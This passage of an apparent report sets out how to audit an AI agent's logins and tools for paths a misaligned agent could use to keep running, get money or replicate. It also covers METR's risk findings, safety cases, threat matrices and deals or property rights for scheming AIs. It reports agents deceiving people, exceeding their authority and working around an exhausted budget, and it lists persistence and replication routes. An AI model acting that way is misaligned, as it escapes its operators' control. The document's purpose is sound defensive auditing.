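The ranking depends on the list of paths, and the list above has a mistake. Virtual machines and rented servers normally come with their own schedulers, so the agent does not need the company's. With this correction, V by itself is a harm path, and so are P and E together. The Shapley values become 2/3 for V, 1/6 each for P and E, and 0 for S. The scheduler drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and removing it blocks no path. Even removing both S and V, which looked like a free and complete solution, leaves the agent able to use the card and the mailbox to rent a server.

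The error is easy to spot in an example with four affordances, but real systems have many more. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to extend, several times over months if necessary, and admits there is always a chance you forgot an attack. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

The probabilities are also guesses. If the rented server would succeed 60% of the time instead of 20%, removing V would achieve nothing, because the agent would already prefer to rent. Even careful estimates can differ widely. Murray and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime, and for one of them asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would increase the risk. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as those of AI models playing the part of experts. The experts also disagreed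 with one another, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. An auditor of a single company's agents will usually have even less data, and so should check whether the ranking changes when the guesses do.

The ranking also changes with the outcome. If the auditor is worried about the agent spending money without authorisation, the card is a harm path by itself and gets a value of 1, while the other three tools get 0. To combine outcomes, the auditor has to judge how bad each one is. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Shapley values are linear, so the auditor can calculate them separately for each outcome, weight them by severity and add them. In the original example, suppose unauthorised spending is w times as bad as unauthorised running. The card then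 scores 1/12 + w and the scheduler 7/12, so the card ranks higher if w is more than a half.

### Payments, persistence and physical reach

Given these results, payments, persistence and physical reach probably can't be put in a single ranking. Murray and colleagues got a similar result for the four factors in their nine models: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage. No factor was the main source of added risk in every model.

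Money and persistence are complements for an agent that seeks long-term power. An agent that restarts every night will still stop when it can't pay for a model, unless someone else is paying. Money, in turn, is only useful after a session ends if the agent can keep running to spend it. If an agent has only one of the two, the one it lacks is therefore more dangerous to add.

| What the agent already has | What would add most |
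|---|---|
| A way to restart, but no money | A payment method or free access to a model |
| Money, but nothing that outlasts the session | A scheduler, a server or a copied wallet key |
| Both, but sellers check its identity | A person willing to open accounts for it |
| A company's own chips and models | More computing power that it can use without asking |

The last row describes agents that do research inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes tracking everything such agents can use without human approval, especially the computing power they can allot to their own experiments. A payment card would give these agents little, since they already have most of what they might buy.

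Physical reach usually ranks below the other two under this motive, because money can buy it and few ways of causing harm require it. It ranks first when the harmful outcome is physical, or when the agent needs someone to pass an identity check. This rough order doesn't hold for an agent that wants a high score or a finished task, which may value a file containing the answers, or a password to the system blocking its work, more than any of the three.

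## Carrying out the audit and checking that it works

The purchasing agent's ranking reversed because the auditor had overlooked that virtual machines come with their own schedulers. A colleague could have spotted the mistake, but only if the auditor had written down the affordances and the paths. The auditor should therefore keep a record at each step. There is no standard procedure, so the one below combines steps from hazard analysis, security engineering and outside reviews of AI companies.

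| Step | What the auditor does | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the boundary | Decides what belongs to the system: the model, its memory, tools and logins, other agents that share any of these, and people who act on its messages | A diagram, and a list of omissions with reasons |
| List affordances | Copies the intended ones from the operator's settings, then uses the agent's login to look for others | An inventory showing who granted each item, who can withdraw it and when it expires |
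| Fix the motives | Chooses which aims to assume | A dated statement of each aim |
| Trace harm paths | Works out which sets of affordances suffice for each harmful outcome | The paths, including rejected ones, with reasons |
| Remove or limit access | Agrees with the operator how to break each path | The decision, the person responsible and the result of a test |
| Repeat | Starts again when something relevant changes | The versions of the model and tools, and the changes that would make the audit invalid |

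An operator's settings show only what the operator meant to provide, so someone has to log in as the agent to find extras such as the schedulers on the purchasing agent's virtual machines. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar checks for agents inside AI companies. Assessors would find out whether agents can obtain login keys, computing power or data that their tasks do not require, and how agents get extra permissions.

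The auditor should write the statement of motives before tracing any paths. Otherwise, they may pick whichever motive justifies a ranking they already prefer.

Removing access requires someone with the authority to do it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a typical AI company's controls from published safety frameworks and laws. They found a named role that could expand an AI system's deployment, but none that could reduce it. Companies may have such a person without saying so publicly. An operator can check by writing the name of someone with that authority next to every item in the inventory.

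Audits also go out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends naming in advance the events that should trigger a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in measured ability or a wider deployment. For an infrastructure audit, the list should also include any new tool, and any new agent that gains access to a shared system. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because AI companies often change their internal systems. Few operators could afford that, but ordinary software could compare an agent's current logins with the inventory every night and report any difference.

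### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The closest large-scale precedent for this audit is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

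METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how it monitors its agents, and found weaknesses.

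METR's evidence on motive also favours the two narrower assumptions. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

However, an agent with a narrow motive may want more of the infrastructure than expected. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that models usually have to finish tasks within a limit on computing power, so extra computing power helps them succeed. In one case METR documented, a model had to use a particular account to reach an older AI model, but the account had run out of credit. The model searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. An auditor who assumes the agent only wants to finish its task should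 therefore check what happens when the agent's budget runs out.

An agent may also have access to a resource without being able to use it well. 80,000 Hours describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four attempts. In spring 2026, an auditor could reasonably have given a path that relies on earned income a low chance of success, but would need to revise that estimate for each new model.

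METR's assessment estimates whether a rogue deployment could happen but, unlike an infrastructure audit, does not rank the logins and tools that would contribute to one. It also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, and they could redact non-public details. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

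METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report on the four companies seems to have appeared by early December. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers one company and assesses how much AI is speeding up research there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. However, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

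### Assessing a model without its tools

METR considered models together with their surroundings, whereas Google DeepMind relied mainly on tests of the model alone when it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Engineers call this kind of structured, evidence-backed argument a safety case. DeepMind reasoned that to do severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

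Barrett and colleagues sketched the system that such an argument would have to cover. The 11 components in their sketch include the agent's memory, the software that assembles its prompts, the gateway to its tools, the access controls and the people who review its work. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these components, the language model.

This matters most for situational awareness. A model that shows little knowledge of its surroundings in a short test may learn a lot about them once deployed, from its instructions, the files it opens and notes from earlier sessions. The test result, even if accurate for the model, may then not hold for the agent built on it. An infrastructure auditor would find this problem while making the inventory, when asking what the agent's memory contains and who can write to it.

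The reviewers also dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. This happened without concealment or skill, because the company had a privileged route for updates and the ordinary checks failed.

Barrett and colleagues exposed a gap in DeepMind's argument but did not show that the system was dangerous, because they did not test Gemini with its tools. They also praise the safety case for being unusually open about how it might fail. Outside review can be slow. Their six reviewers, each working about one day a week, took three months to complete one round, and DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors released within four months.

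### The threat matrix as a checklist

An auditor who has an inventory still has to think of harm paths. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, which a security practitioner posted online in April 2026, can help. It uses the format of MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, but the attacker is a misaligned agent. The agent's tactics include discovering what is around it, acquiring resources, copying data or model weights out, replicating and persisting. Each technique's entry gives the evidence that agents can do it, a label from "Full" to "Proposed", and possible defences.

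To use the matrix as a checklist, the auditor lists the inventory items that would make each technique possible. For the purchasing agent, the auditor lists the payment card under acquiring funds and the mailbox under recruiting people, since the agent could use it to contact a freelancer. The auditor may not have thought of the mailbox as a way for the agent to get physical tasks done.

The matrix's labels are less useful than its list of techniques. The matrix relies on published tests, many a year or more old, and its author warns that current models are probably more capable. It labels recursive replication, in which copies make further copies, "Theoretical" and puts success near 0%. Air and colleagues have since reported a chain of three copies, although under easy conditions. An auditor should therefore dismiss a technique because the agent lacks the necessary access, not because of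 its label.

The matrix also has gaps. It has no separate entry for scheduled jobs, although MITRE's catalogue does. It is based on an agent that wants to replicate and resist shutdown, so it is of little help with an agent that wants a high score. For example, it has no entry for reaching the program that grades a test. The author says the list is not exhaustive and invites additions.

### STRIDE and STPA

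Engineers already have methods for finding what could go wrong in a system. One of them, STRIDE, is a checklist of six security threats: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst considers each threat for each part of the system.

Several researchers find STRIDE inadequate for AI agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) objects that STRIDE treats a system's design as static, and *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds threats specific to AI. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) puts collusion and unexpected group behaviour under a separate heading, and its protocol does not defend against them. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a newer catalogue of threats, includes strategic and deceptive misalignment.

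A misaligned agent may not need to do any of the six things STRIDE lists. An agent that schedules a job with its own login has not impersonated anyone or gained new privileges, and the log correctly records what it did. At OpenAI, an analyst using STRIDE would probably have looked for the kind of flaw that gave agents administrator control of the software store, and staff did fix such flaws. The analyst would have had less reason to object to notes that agents left in the store using ordinary permissions.

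STPA, short for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from safety engineering and needs no adversary. Analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, such as "the operator stops the agent", they ask whether harm could follow if:

- nobody takes the action
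- someone takes it when they should not, or does it wrongly
- it comes too early, too late or out of order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. That point applies well to agents, because a scheduler that restarts an unwanted agent is working as designed.

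*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an imagined AI company's research agent, which can browse the web and edit a code repository. One unsafe action it identifies is using file storage to keep information after the agent's memory has been reset. About a year later, OpenAI's agents used a shared store as a memory, though Mylius considered a single agent and not messages between several.

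The table gives a judgement of how well each method would do on problems from earlier sections. Nobody has tested the methods side by side on these problems.

| Problem | STRIDE | STPA | Audit with an assumed motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the agent's login | Yes, as spoofing | Only if the analyst considers outsiders | Only if removing unneeded logins happens to help |
| Agents leave programs running by accident | Only if the programs overload the server | Yes, as an action that goes on too long | Perhaps, as a way to keep running |
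| A permitted job restarts a stopped agent | Probably not | Yes, when asking how stopping the agent could fail | Yes, and early on |
| Agents leave notes in a store they all use | Probably not | If the diagram shows that they share it | If the auditor counts contact as something they want |

STPA covers the most problems but takes a lot of work. Mylius numbers at least 24 control actions, and asking four questions about each makes at least 96 questions before anyone looks for causes. Assuming a motive gives the auditor a place to begin. An operator with time for both methods could use the motive to choose which control actions to analyse first, and use STPA to look for accidents that serve nobody's aim.

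### Testing the audit

An audit can look thorough and still miss an important path, so one check is to have two teams audit the same system independently and compare their lists. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts using STPA would plausibly identify different hazards, which they regard as normal for methods that rely on judgement.

The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many paths both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by counting how many fish from one catch turn up in a second. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ paths, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Suppose one team finds 12 paths, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimate is 20 paths, of which the teams have found 16, so about 4 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both teams will find the obvious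 paths and may share blind spots, especially if they used the same checklist.

Outside reviews of company reports are a weaker version of this test. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These disagreements are useful, but METR was responding to Anthropic's argument rather than starting from scratch. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report.

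The operator could also test the auditors by planting flaws in a copy of the system, such as an old login key that opens a cloud account, and seeing whether they find them. According to the policy site Policy Gradients, researchers did something similar by planting a hidden goal in a model. Auditors found it only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only question the model failed to find it. This suggests varying how much access infrastructure auditors have and recording what they miss.

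Small trials give little evidence that an audit method works. A method that misses a quarter of all paths would still find all ten planted paths in a trial about 6% of the time. Planted paths may also be easier to find than real ones, because someone had to think of them.

Real incidents avoid that problem. An organiser could give auditors a description of a system as it was before an incident, without telling them what happened. Suppose each description lists 20 shared systems and the auditors pick the three they consider most dangerous. They would include the right one by luck 15% of the time, so a single success means little, but the chance of succeeding by luck in at least four of five incidents would be about 1 in 450. The attack on Hugging Face is too famous for this, since human auditors have read about it and AI models may have met it in training. The private incident reports that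 METR has received from companies would be better material.

Google has tested STPA on the reliability of its services, though not on AI agents. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about the defects earlier. This is encouraging, though the estimate of preventable incidents relies on hindsight.

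Auditors can also make predictions and score them. A harm path is a claim about what the agent's access allows, so a tester can check it without waiting for an agent to misbehave. For example, the auditor might give an 80% chance that a tester using only the agent's logins can rent a server within a day. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The auditor scores 0.04 if the tester succeeds and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so forecasts that don't beat that on average are no more useful than answering 50% every time. In May, METR predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust in the coming months, but its summary gives no figure to score.

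An auditor who flags everything would do well on all these tests, so the false alarm rate matters too. Wang and colleagues found that most of the alarms from their scanner of paired skills were false. In an infrastructure audit, a false alarm is a flagged path that a competent tester cannot complete. A path that works is not a false alarm, even if no agent has ever used it, though it may be a low priority.

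### AI models as auditors

Large systems have more logins and tools than people can check by hand, so operators will want AI models to do much of the work. Mylius suggests that a systematic method such as STPA would let models do more of the analysis. But the audit assumes the agent might be misaligned, and the auditor may be a copy of the same model. A copy with the same long-term aim would have a reason to leave the most useful affordances off the list.

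Companies already face this conflict when they monitor their agents. 80,000 Hours says that companies use their own models for this because it is difficult to get permission to use a competitor's. Staff can test such a monitor by showing it invented examples of misconduct and seeing whether it reports them. They can test an auditor in the same way, by planting harm paths and seeing whether it finds them. Missing them shows that the auditor is unreliable, but finding them is weaker evidence that it is reliable, since a model might recognise that the cases were planted.

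A model from another company is less likely to share the agent's aims, though it may make similar mistakes. Honest models can also make mistakes, as the agents that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face did.

People can check what an AI auditor adds much more easily than what it leaves out, because a tester will soon discover that a proposed harm path does not exist, while the omission of a real one may go unnoticed. Operators can therefore let AI models add items to the inventory and the list of paths, but require a person to approve any removal. Ordinary software can produce the basic list of active logins and permissions, so that no model decides what to include.

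The finished audit also needs protection, because an agent that read it could learn which of its tools are most useful and how to combine them. OpenAI's agents had already used a published paper about their test. An operator should keep the audit's records where none of the audited agents can read them, and include that storage in the next inventory.

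## When to refuse the agent what it wants, and when to provide it

An audit lists what a misaligned agent could use, but an honest agent could use nearly all of it too. If money and computing power help with almost any goal, as Bostrom argues, they also help with the goal the operator set. Anthropic notes that the access agents need to be useful in AI research also makes sabotage plausible. A critic can therefore object that an operator who acted on the audit would have to remove everything useful, leaving an agent that is safe but can't do its work.

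### Weighing the loss against the harm

Whether to remove an item should depend on how much the removal would hurt the task and how much harm it would prevent, not just on whether a misaligned agent would want the item. This comparison can favor removing one item and keeping another, even when both would be useful to a misaligned agent.

Let L be the yearly loss to the task from removing an item, and D the damage if the harmful outcome occurs. Let p be the chance that the agent tries to bring that outcome about within a year, and Δv the amount by which the removal lowers its chance of success if it tries. Removing the item is worthwhile if

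p × Δv × D > L.

In the invented example of the purchasing agent, removing the right to create virtual machines lowers the agent's chance of staying on from 0.5 to 0.2, so Δv is 0.3. Suppose the machines save the company $2,000 a year and an agent running without permission would do $500,000 of damage. The company should remove the machines if p is above about 1.3%. Removing only the agent's email would leave its chance of staying on at 0.5, so Δv is 0 and the company should not do it, whatever p is.

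The comparison can't settle the matter if reasonable estimates of p fall on both sides of the break-even point. One reviewer might estimate 0.1% and another 10%, without enough evidence to show that either is wrong. The comparison also gives little guidance if the damage could be so large that even a tiny p would justify removal. In other cases, the gains and losses fall on different people. OpenAI stood to gain from its security test, but Hugging Face suffered the attack, so a calculation limited to OpenAI's interests would have left out the harm to Hugging Face.

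An operator in this position can look for narrower access that keeps most of the benefit. If there isn't any, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people who might be harmed should have a say.

### Attention, workarounds and published lists

Reviewers who spend time on misaligned agents have less time for accidents, hijacked agents and human misuse. Fortune (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases, or about 0.4%, in which a system departed from its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. Reviewers can't use this figure to decide how to divide their time, because some of the cases may have been simple mistakes and there is no matching figure for hijacking or misuse.

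At present, the threat that gets neglected is usually the misaligned agent, since none of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed was designed to contain one. But an operator whose agents have no spending cap and hold passwords they don't need should fix those problems first, because the fixes help against every kind of adversary and against accidents.

Restrictions can also push people towards unsupervised tools. If a company's agent cannot open a customer's file, an employee in a hurry might paste the file into a personal chatbot account, where the company can't see what happens to it. This is plausible, but there seems to be no good measurement of how often it happens with AI agents. Operators can collect evidence by recording the requests their agent could not carry out and asking staff a week later how they got the work done.

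The third drawback is that future models may read published lists of what a misaligned agent would want. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Anthropic partly blames its models' misaligned behaviour on dystopian science fiction in their training data. A list could also help an agent that already wants these things. But general lists have been public since Omohundro's 2007 paper, so another general list probably adds much less risk than a leak of one company's own audit would.

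### Providing what the agent wants

Some researchers instead use the list of wants to find things that developers should provide. If an agent can get what it wants by behaving well, it has less reason to take it without permission.

The simplest approach is to give the agent what it wants when that is easy to do. Suppose a grader scores work from 0 to 1. Honest work on a hard task averages 0.5, while cheating scores 1 if undetected and 0 if caught. An agent that wants only a high score does better by cheating if the chance of detection is below 50%. Now suppose the developer guarantees 0.9 to any agent not caught breaking the rules, and adds up to 0.1 for quality. Honest work then averages 0.95, so cheating is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 5%. The disadvantage is that good work now scores only slightly higher than bad work, so the agent may not try as hard.

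A more ambitious version is to pay the agent to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes such deals with scheming AI systems that are too weak to have a good chance of taking power themselves. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws it knew about. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. The foundation would probably invest most of it until people could tell whether the AI had kept its word.

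Such an AI may have few good alternatives. More capable models will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. It might therefore prefer a modest payment from humans to a future that another misaligned AI controls.

Both versions depend on the agent wanting things that take few resources to provide and add little to its power. The agent must also believe the promise, and someone must be able to check that the agent complies.

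### Are the wants cheap?

Whether to give an agent what it wants depends on its motive. Giving it a high score takes almost no resources, but an agent seeking long-term power may always want more. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that even some power-seeking agents would be satisfied with a very small share of all future resources, because their wants are limited.

An agent can be satisfied with a much smaller offer if there is a ceiling on how much it wants. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of seizing everything by force, and thinks there is a 10% chance that humans will keep their promise. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will accept only if humans offer more than 10% of everything, since 10% × 10% = 1%. If a small fixed amount would satisfy it completely, it will accept that amount, because a 10% chance of getting it is better than a 1% chance.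 This assumes that a failed attempt wouldn't leave the agent worse off and that it doesn't care who else ends up in control. If either assumption is wrong, a smaller offer might be enough.

No AI company can promise anyone a tenth of the future. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that companies may lack the authority to offer what an AI wants, and puts the chance of a large, clearly recognisable range of mutually acceptable terms at less than 80%. It also argues that if a want takes extremely little to satisfy, making the AI earn it may be morally wrong. That is a further reason to satisfy such wants, and to do so without bargaining.

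According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop deceiving experimenters if it could object to tasks it disliked. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted a deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering a donation changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to raise its objections with Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work. What mattered to this model may therefore have been easy to provide, though one older model's objections to certain tasks are weak evidence of what a power-seeking agent would accept.

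The organisers of a tournament described in *Making deals with AIs* are also making simple offers to current models and plan to adjust their approach as they learn.

### Would the agent believe the promise?

Developers control most of what an AI system sees, so they could show it forged contracts and invented payment records. If a fake offer works as well as a real one and costs less, a self-interested company will make the fake one. An AI that understands this has reason to distrust every offer. Companies also routinely test models in invented situations, so a model may reasonably suspect that a deal is another test.

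Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that developers should sometimes refrain from lying to AI systems so that they can negotiate credibly. One proposal is to attach an "honest" tag only to genuine offers. The more situations a company covers with such a policy, the more tests it has to give up.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic about solving this problem than most earlier work. It argues that an AI doing advanced research inside a company would need accurate knowledge of the field, including how hard it is to deceive a model. Such an AI could judge whether forging the evidence for a deal would take more resources than keeping the promise. The argument applies to future systems, because current models have no source of information that their developers can't tamper with.

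It also recommends payments that the AI can verify immediately and nobody can take back. This is probably the most practical answer, but it makes a mistaken deal harder to correct.

### Can anyone check compliance?

Some of what a company might buy from an AI is easy to check. If the AI demonstrates an ability it has been hiding, researchers can see the result straight away. They may need years to tell whether its safety research is its best work, and a promise not to seize power is even harder to verify.

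Redwood Research proposes keeping records and paying the AI later, when better tools may reveal what it was trying to do. This would not work for an AI that wants payment now. It also leaves the company relying on unverified work in the meantime, which may be a greater risk than overpaying for it.

The deal must also bind the other copies of the model, since one copy could accept while others carried on as before. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement so that every copy knows of it, but a copy could know about the agreement and still break it.

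Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. Transformer points out that if a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. A single payment for coming forward would reduce this incentive, because further scheming would earn nothing extra.

### Does the gift add much power?

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring. Payments that score high on both are the most likely to help an AI take over, but they are also the ones a power-seeking agent would want most. Offering only the safest payments may therefore not persuade the most dangerous agents.

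Giving an agent something harmless can still have a bad effect if the agent has more than one aim. Suppose an agent mostly wants high scores but also has some interest in long-term power. While its score is uncertain, it may spend most of its effort on scoring well. Once the score is guaranteed, its interest in power may have more influence on what it does. Developers would therefore need some evidence that the agent has no remaining ambitious aim, which is much harder to get than evidence that it likes high scores.

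### Property for AI systems

Letting AI systems own property would give them the most power of any proposal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that future systems as capable as people should be able to own things, make contracts and sue for harm, as corporations can. They start with a game in which humans and AI systems can each attack the other side, permanently disempowering it, or leave it alone. The payoffs are illustrative, and the basic conflict depends only on their order.

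| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| AIs leave the humans alone | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000.

Protecting AIs from shutdown would not reliably solve this. Suppose a law lets people exploit AIs but not destroy them, and changes the payoffs in the bottom-left cell to 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for the humans. The AIs then prefer obeying to attacking, and the humans prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 to the attacker instead of 5,000, no way of dividing that payoff works. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves the humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs might also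 doubt that people would keep honouring the protection.

Trade is different because both sides gain from each exchange. Salib and Goldstein argue that many small contracts could eventually make peace worth more than victory. Even then, mutual attack remains a possible outcome in their model, so peace also depends on each side expecting the other to cooperate.

They acknowledge that property would let AIs buy computing power, weapons or political influence. They reply that an AI will stay peaceful as long as it expects to gain more from trade than from conflict, even if it would probably win a conflict. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of all resources. Each can expect only 40% from fighting, so both would be better off avoiding war and splitting the 20% it would destroy. This incentive disappears if an AI becomes so powerful that it could win with almost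 no losses.

Salib and Goldstein would also let AIs own property only if they don't use it to become better able to harm people, and would deny them the rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their affairs private. These limits are sensible but hard to enforce, because someone would have to monitor everything an AI buys.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a similar model to ask when a powerful misaligned AI would trade with people instead of robbing them. In the simplest case, the AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from theft that is punished. People will punish theft only if doing so leaves them better off than letting it go. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival, and that the AI cares little about the future. Even if people avoid that outcome,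 they may still be badly off under an AI that takes much of what they produce. The argument assumes that the AI continues to want human output.

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would want to preserve the legal system that protects it, because every owner would fear being next if seizing property became normal. In an interview with AXRP (2026), he distinguishes his proposal from Salib and Goldstein's, in which AIs still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. His argument could therefore hold even if human labour lost its value. However, AI owners might agree to respect one another's property and take everyone else's.

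Other proposals differ on whether people could still turn the systems off. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing power they need to exist. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could still shut down AIs that had rights, because the law already balances rights against one another and sets procedures for overriding them. The second proposal is safer, but a fast-moving agent could do a lot of harm if the shutdown had to wait for a hearing.

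Letting an agent own property would also put more distance between its actions and the people who could correct them, which was Buterin's objection to self-funding agents. Even if Salib and Goldstein are right about future systems, their argument is not a reason for a company to open a bank account for its purchasing agent today.

### Satisfying a want or enlarging the means

An operator deciding whether to give an agent something it wants can ask whether the item would satisfy that want or make the agent more able to pursue other wants. The operator has to guess the agent's motive to answer the first part, but can answer the second without knowing what the agent wants, because it depends mostly on what the item can do.

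| What the operator provides | Want it might satisfy | Other uses for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A high score that nobody uses for training | Scoring well | Almost none |
| A person who hears its objections | Having a say in its tasks | Few, unless it can manipulate that person |
| A donation to a charity it chooses | Helping a cause | Few, if someone checks the recipient |
| Computing time for one isolated program | Doing a favourite activity | Few |
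| Computing time for any purpose | Doing a favourite activity | Running copies, making plans, earning money |
| Money in its own wallet | Anything for sale | Anything a seller will provide without an identity check |

The two rows on computing time show that the same want can be safe to grant in one form and unsafe in another. Transformer mentions anecdotal evidence that Claude, given tokens to spend freely, uses them to draw fractals. A developer could provide a program that only draws fractals and has no network connection. If the agent keeps asking for unrestricted computing time instead, it may want something other than fractals.

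A promise to store a model's weights instead of deleting them is harder to classify. It might satisfy an agent that only wants to avoid deletion, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to finish a job, because a stored model can't work. For an agent that wants long-term power, storage preserves the chance that someone will run it again. A company that makes this promise should therefore keep the weights offline and not promise to run them.
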